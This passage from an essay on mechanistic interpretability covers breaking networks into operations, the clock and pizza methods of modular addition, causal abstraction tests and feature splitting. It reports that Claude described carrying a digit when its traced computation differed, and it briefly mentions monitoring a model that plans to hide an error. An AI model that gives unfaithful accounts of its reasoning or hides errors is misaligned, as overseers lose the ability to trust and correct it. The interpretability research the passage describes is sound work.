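Findings inside a network can, however, suggest which behaviour to test next. If GPT-2 small does pick out the second item in a pair, breaking up the pair should make it perform worse. One test would compare "John went to the shop. Mary went there too. John gave a drink to" with the same passage rewritten so that Mary goes first. If breaking up the pair hurts performance more when Mary comes second, the model fails under different conditions in the two orders, which is a good case for treating them as two capacities. If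 it hurts performance equally in both orders, or not at all, it would be simpler to keep one capacity and re-examine the supposed difference in the circuits.

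## Finding the operations in a learned computation

Researchers can have a very faithful circuit without knowing what any of its components does. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, criticize a great many studies of neural networks for localizing components without identifying the operations they perform. A study may locate a neuron (one of the simple units that make up an MLP) without specifying its operation, or map a circuit without splitting the computation into steps. Vilas and colleagues mention the Mary and John study as a good exception.

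Vilas and colleagues illustrate the danger with factual recall, as when a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers had found that MLPs in the middle layers of a GPT model carry such facts, but a later study showed that knowing where a fact is does not guarantee that editing those MLPs will change it. Vilas and colleagues suspect that researchers had assigned the MLPs the wrong operation, because nobody had worked out step by step how the model produces the answer. Similarly, neuroscientists knew for a long time which brain circuits take part in processing speech, but they understood each structure's contribution better only after proposing the computational steps.

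### What single neurons do

Some work from 2026 describes operations, at least for single neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron by what it adds to the model's output, rather than by the texts that make it fire, as is usually done. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron fires does not mention John. The neuron performs the same operation in both cases, even though its inputs make it seem to do unrelated things.

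Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, traced which earlier components drive each neuron in a much larger model and how later components use its output. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed a neuron, activity simulated from its description repaired 73% as much of the damage as the best possible simulation could have.

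This goes a fair way towards answering Vilas and colleagues, but only for the operations. An analysis also needs what Cummins calls the program, the way the operations are organised. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain why the program may be hard to read off a network even when its parts are interpretable. Two components that never act together on real text may still have a strong connection, because the model passes many signals through the same few dimensions. Someone reading the connections as a program would mistake this connection for a step. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, observe that finding circuits can be treated as an optimisation problem, but that describing what a circuit's parts do still typically takes a lot of manual work.

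### Modular addition

Researchers have worked out both the operations and the organisation for a few small networks. The best-known case is modular addition, which is addition that starts again from 0 on reaching a fixed number *n*, as the hours do on a clock face. With *n* = 12, 9 + 5 is 14, which leaves a remainder of 2. A person would probably add the numbers and subtract 12 if necessary. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, had learned to do something else:

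1. It places each number on a circle. With *n* = 12, each unit is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5.
2. It adds the two angles, *x* and *y*, without ever representing them as angles.
3. It gives every candidate answer a score, cos(*x* + *y* − *z*), where *z* is the candidate's own angle. The score is highest when *z* matches the sum.

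The second step relies on two trigonometric identities:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

For 9 and 5, the first gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, the position of 2. The network doesn't need to subtract 12, because going past 360° has the same effect.

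On a single circle, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbors. If the correct answer is 2, it scores cos 0° = 1, while 1 and 3 each score cos 30°, or 0.87. The network therefore uses several circles, each with its own frequency. On a circle of frequency 5, each unit is 5 × 30 = 150°, so 1 and 3 are each 150° from 2. The table shows the scores for this example.

| Candidate answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
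|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The second circle increases the lead from 0.13 to 1. Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies in their networks. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove that a handful is enough even for large *n*. If a network uses *m* frequencies picked at random, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than a fraction *δ* of its own score, with probability at least *ρ*, as long as

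*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) / (ln(π/*δ*) − 1)

A lead of a tenth (*δ* = 0.1) with 90% probability (*ρ* = 0.9) requires six frequencies when *n* is 113, the value Nanda and colleagues used, and only eight when *n* is ten times larger.

This is an excellent analysis by Cummins's measures. The operations are simple and quite different in kind from modular addition, and most of the explanation comes from how they fit together. Few people would have come up with this analysis by thinking about the task.

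### The clock and the pizza

Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks could learn a different method. They called Nanda's method the clock and the new one the pizza. A pizza network also places the numbers on circles, but then averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

For 9 and 5, the average of (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5) is about (−0.43, −0.25), which is in the direction of 210°, halfway between 270° and 150°. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is 60° again. In general,

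(cos *x* + cos *y*) / 2 = cos((*x* − *y*) / 2) × cos((*x* + *y*) / 2)

and the same holds for the sines if one replaces the last cosine with a sine. So the line on which the average lies depends on the sum of the two numbers, which is what the network needs. How far the average lies from the centre depends on their difference. The numbers 9 and 3 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their average is exactly at the centre, and this circle gives no information about the answer. The clock has no such blind spot, because its result is always the same distance from the centre.

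A pizza network's scores therefore vary with the difference between the two inputs, although the correct answer depends only on their sum. This is an incidental effect like those of Cummins's multiplying machines, and Zhong and colleagues used it to distinguish the two methods. They also found networks that contained both methods.

### One algorithm or two

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. Since 12 = 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 have no common factor, one can find 9 + 5 modulo 12 without calculating 14. When divided by 3, the numbers 9 and 5 leave remainders 0 and 2, so the answer must leave 2, and could be 2, 5, 8 or 11. When divided by 4, they both leave 1, so the answer must again leave 2, and could be 2, 6 or 10. The answer is 2 because it is the only number in both lists.

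A circle of frequency 4 sorts numbers this way, because it puts 2, 5, 8 and 11 at the same point. A circle of frequency 3 does the same for 2, 6 and 10. When *n* is prime, no circle puts two different numbers at the same point, but each circle still puts some numbers close together. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset (a coset is a group of numbers that share a remainder). In the table above, 1, 2 and 3 score at least 0.87 at frequency 1, and 2, 7 and 9 do at frequency 5. Again, only 2 is in both groups. On this account, every network identifies several approximate cosets that contain the answer and selects the number they share, however it combines the two inputs.

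To test this, McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers of one to four layers for many values of *n*. When they replaced the first-layer neurons with simple waves, each with a single frequency, the networks stayed accurate across a wide range of training conditions. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of *n*, as predicted. When *n* was 66, which is not prime, the networks preferred frequencies that give exact groups. Two other results fit the account less well. The later layers of deep transformers also contain waves that depend directly on the sum, and MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned representation of their inputs use every available frequency, which is 29 when *n* is 59. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding a layer reduces this number to a handful, and they acknowledge that the networks may be doing something no one has noticed.

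How many mechanisms there are depends on the level of detail at which one describes the networks.

| Level of detail | Clock | Pizza | Number of mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the network selects an answer | Finds what several approximate groups have in common | The same | One |
| How it combines the two inputs | Adds the angles | Averages the points | Two |
| The individual weights | Different in every trained network | Different in every trained network | As many as there are networks |

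The clock and the pizza are different procedures by Buller's definition of strong equivalence, because their intermediate states do not match one to one. On a circle of frequency 1, the pizza puts both 9 + 3 and 10 + 4 at the centre, while the clock puts them 60° apart. But the choice of level also depends on the question, as it did with Dennett's magnets. To explain why a network is less certain about 9 + 3 than about 9 + 5, we need to know that it averages. The common algorithm better explains why networks with different designs all use a handful of frequencies.

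McCracken and colleagues' account is abstract, but it still explains something because it is not true of every possible network. It would be false of a network that had memorised all the sums, or of one that added the numbers and then subtracted *n*. It is also a schema in Darden's sense, because one can fill it in with either method of combining the inputs.

### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text. The obvious way to split this capacity into simpler operations is the method children learn at school. To add 36 and 59, a child adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds it to 3 and 5 to get 9.

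In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds these numbers. They found two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer, arriving at roughly 92. The other looks up the last digits and finds that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95, without carrying a digit. This works if the estimate narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers, because exactly one of them ends in 5. McCracken and colleagues think small networks also do modular addition by finding the number that satisfies several rough conditions.

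Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about several other language models. They found many neurons that each apply a rule of thumb, such as favouring answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction falls in that range. No single rule is enough to give the right answer, but together they usually favour it. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1. It had presumably learned this explanation from texts about arithmetic, separately from learning to add. An investigator who relied on Claude's account would have divided the computation into the wrong operations. Errors might not have exposed the mistake either, because an answer of 85 could come from either a forgotten carry or an estimate about ten too low.

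### Testing a proposed split

Causal abstraction tests a split more directly. The researcher writes the proposed operations as a small causal model in which each variable holds the result of one operation. She then maps each variable to some state of the network, such as the activity of a group of neurons. Next she uses activation patching to replace a mapped state with its value on a second input, and makes the same swap in the small model. The split's score is the share of swaps after which the network and the small model give the same output.

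Patching usually shows only that an output depends on a component, whereas here the split has to predict which output will result.

Suppose a researcher wants to choose between the two ways of adding 36 and 59. In both models, one variable holds the last digit of the answer. A second variable holds the tens digit in the schoolbook model, while in the rival model it holds an estimate, which we can imagine as the range from 88 to 97.

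| Change made while adding 36 and 59 | Schoolbook prediction | Estimate-and-look-up prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Take the last digit from 21 + 43, which is 4 | 94 | 94 |
| Take the last digit from 24 + 35, which is 9 | 99 | 89 |
| Take the carry from 21 + 43, which is 0 | 85 | None, because the model has no carry |

Only the second swap can distinguish the two models, because 89 is the only number between 88 and 97 that ends in 9.

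Researchers can also test a proposed division into operations by building a system that performs them. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, counts this as recomposition, an optional last stage of mechanistic discovery. His example is a 2021 OpenAI project that set out to reverse-engineer the part of an image model that detects curves and then write the same algorithm into a new network from scratch. If the new network detects curves, the proposed operations are sufficient for curve detection. But this result supports only a how-possibly account of the original model, meaning that the model could detect curves this way but may not.

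### When several explanations pass

Even a thorough test may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions, such as "exactly one of these two inputs is on". A network can compute this as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and the intermediate results differ. The study found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and that several algorithms fitted the same network. Sun and Toneva describe this as a many-to-many relationship between algorithms and circuits, which holds whether researchers start from the algorithm or from the circuit.

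Explanations of one network may also contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses a case in which two teams studied networks trained to compose permutations (ways of reordering a list). One team concluded that the networks multiply matrices, and the other that they sort permutations into cosets. Each explanation looked valid by itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between such explanations by their virtues, especially whether they are simple, predict data not used to construct them, and are hard to adjust when a prediction fails. McCracken and colleagues prefer the coset explanation, partly because the same idea also covers modular addition. This broader coverage is a reason to prefer it, though they have not tested the many kinds of task in between.

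The mapping can also make the test too easy to pass. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. For example, suppose a network's state still contains enough information to recover the inputs 36 and 59. A complicated mapping could recover them, compute that there is a carry, and label the state "carry = 1". To swap the carry, it could find another state from which the network happens to output 85. The schoolbook split would then pass the test even though the mapping was doing the arithmetic.

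Most researchers use only linear mappings, which multiply activations by fixed numbers and add up the results. They justify this with the hypothesis that networks represent features linearly. The restriction makes the test much harder to pass, but it may be the wrong restriction. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), some neuroscientists consider linear mappings too permissive, while others consider them needlessly strict. Small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols have developed clearly non-linear representations, but nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large language model trained on ordinary text. Linear mappings are a sensible default for language models, but a failed test could mean either that the split is wrong or that the network represents the variables non-linearly.

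Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recommend comparing every explanation with explicit alternatives. The title refers to a dead salmon that researchers put in a brain scanner in 2009 and showed photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Similarly, several popular interpretability methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A random network is therefore a useful comparison. If a split passes the same test on a random network, its success on the trained network is no evidence for it.

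### Recognising the same algorithm without stating it

Sun and Toneva try to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying that algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering only components that do not affect its behaviour, so each variant should still use the original algorithm. Then they test whether each variant's internal activity is more similar to its own original's than to the other network's. The two networks score 0 if the variants are always more similar to their own originals, and 1 if they are more similar to the other network equally often.

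Sun and Toneva first tried this where they knew the right answer, as Jonas and Kording did with their microprocessor. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. Variants of a single algorithm scored high with one another. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and a sorting algorithm and a counting algorithm averaged 0.01. In the Mary and John task, GPT-2 models scored 0.73 with one another and Pythia models scored 0.92, but the score across the two families was only 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. Two of the Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why.

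If the method is reliable, researchers could analyse a small model and apply the result to a large one. But they would still have to find the operations in the small model and know which components are safe to alter. The score also doesn't determine how many algorithms there are. With a score of 0.43, one could call the four sorting procedures versions of one algorithm or four different ones, as with the clock and the pizza.

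### Feature splitting

Williams and colleagues question the assumption, often implicit in researchers' writing, that a network has one true set of parts to find. Their main example is feature splitting.

Because a neuron may fire for several unrelated reasons, many researchers prefer to describe a network's activity in terms of features. To find features, they train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity of the first as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The experimenter chooses the dictionary's size. In a small dictionary, a single feature might respond to all cars. A larger one might have separate features for taxis, vans and racing cars, and none for cars in general. Researchers have no principled way to decide which dictionary is right, and many see this as a sign that they have not yet found the true features.

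Williams and colleagues reply that there may be no single correct decomposition to find. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one, and a component at one level often has its own mechanism at the level below. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, so one that is good for controlling a model's output may not be the best for detecting deception.

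Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the opposite view. They think that the structure a network learns is itself an explanation of its behaviour, and that this explanation is unique. In their view, researchers' explanations are better the more closely they match it layer by layer, and matching the outputs isn't enough. This is a good reason to reject the schoolbook account of how Claude adds. However, any explanation in terms of carries or circles, rather than raw activations, needs a mapping between those terms and the activations, so Sutter and colleagues' problem still applies.

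Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* offers some support for the idea of natural parts. He trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller versions had neurons for broad categories, such as cars, where larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. Here the network itself changed, whereas in feature splitting, which looks similar, the experimenter changes only the dictionary. If Cammarata is right that neurons are the natural units, a given network has a definite set of them, though the number of jobs each neuron does is less definite. He estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses he examined in one language model have one main job, but he says the figure depends on what counts as "one thing".

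The pluralists seem to be right that features at different levels of detail, such as one for cars and one for taxis, can both be real. The same is true of the clock and the approximate remainder method. But if two descriptions at the same level imply different results for a swap, at most one of them is right. Swaps can also test feature splitting. If replacing the taxi feature with the van feature changes the model's answer to the question under study, an explanation of that answer needs the finer features. Otherwise, the coarser car feature is enough.

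### How hard complete accounts have proved

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted its priorities towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while methods of translating a model's internal activity into text were making progress. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

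These decisions are only indirect evidence of the difficulty, because teams also drop long projects when something else becomes urgent. Lindsey mentions several urgent matters, including investigations of real incidents and models' growing ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning. The encouraging studies of neurons by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues had also appeared only weeks before.

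*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) gives more direct evidence. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters on simple algorithmic tasks. They believe they more or less fully understand networks with up to 32 parameters, but they put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and did not succeed. Researchers may come to understand larger networks, since the standard of understanding used here is strict and Hilton thinks the field has spent too little time on networks of this size. But language models have billions of parameters, and a complete account of one would have to cover many capacities.

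Unlike functional analysis, the translation methods that Anthropic now favours are meant to describe what a network represents at a given moment, not the operation that produced it. That description may be enough for monitoring, since someone who learns that a model is planning to hide an error can step in without knowing how it arrived at the plan. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on these methods, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
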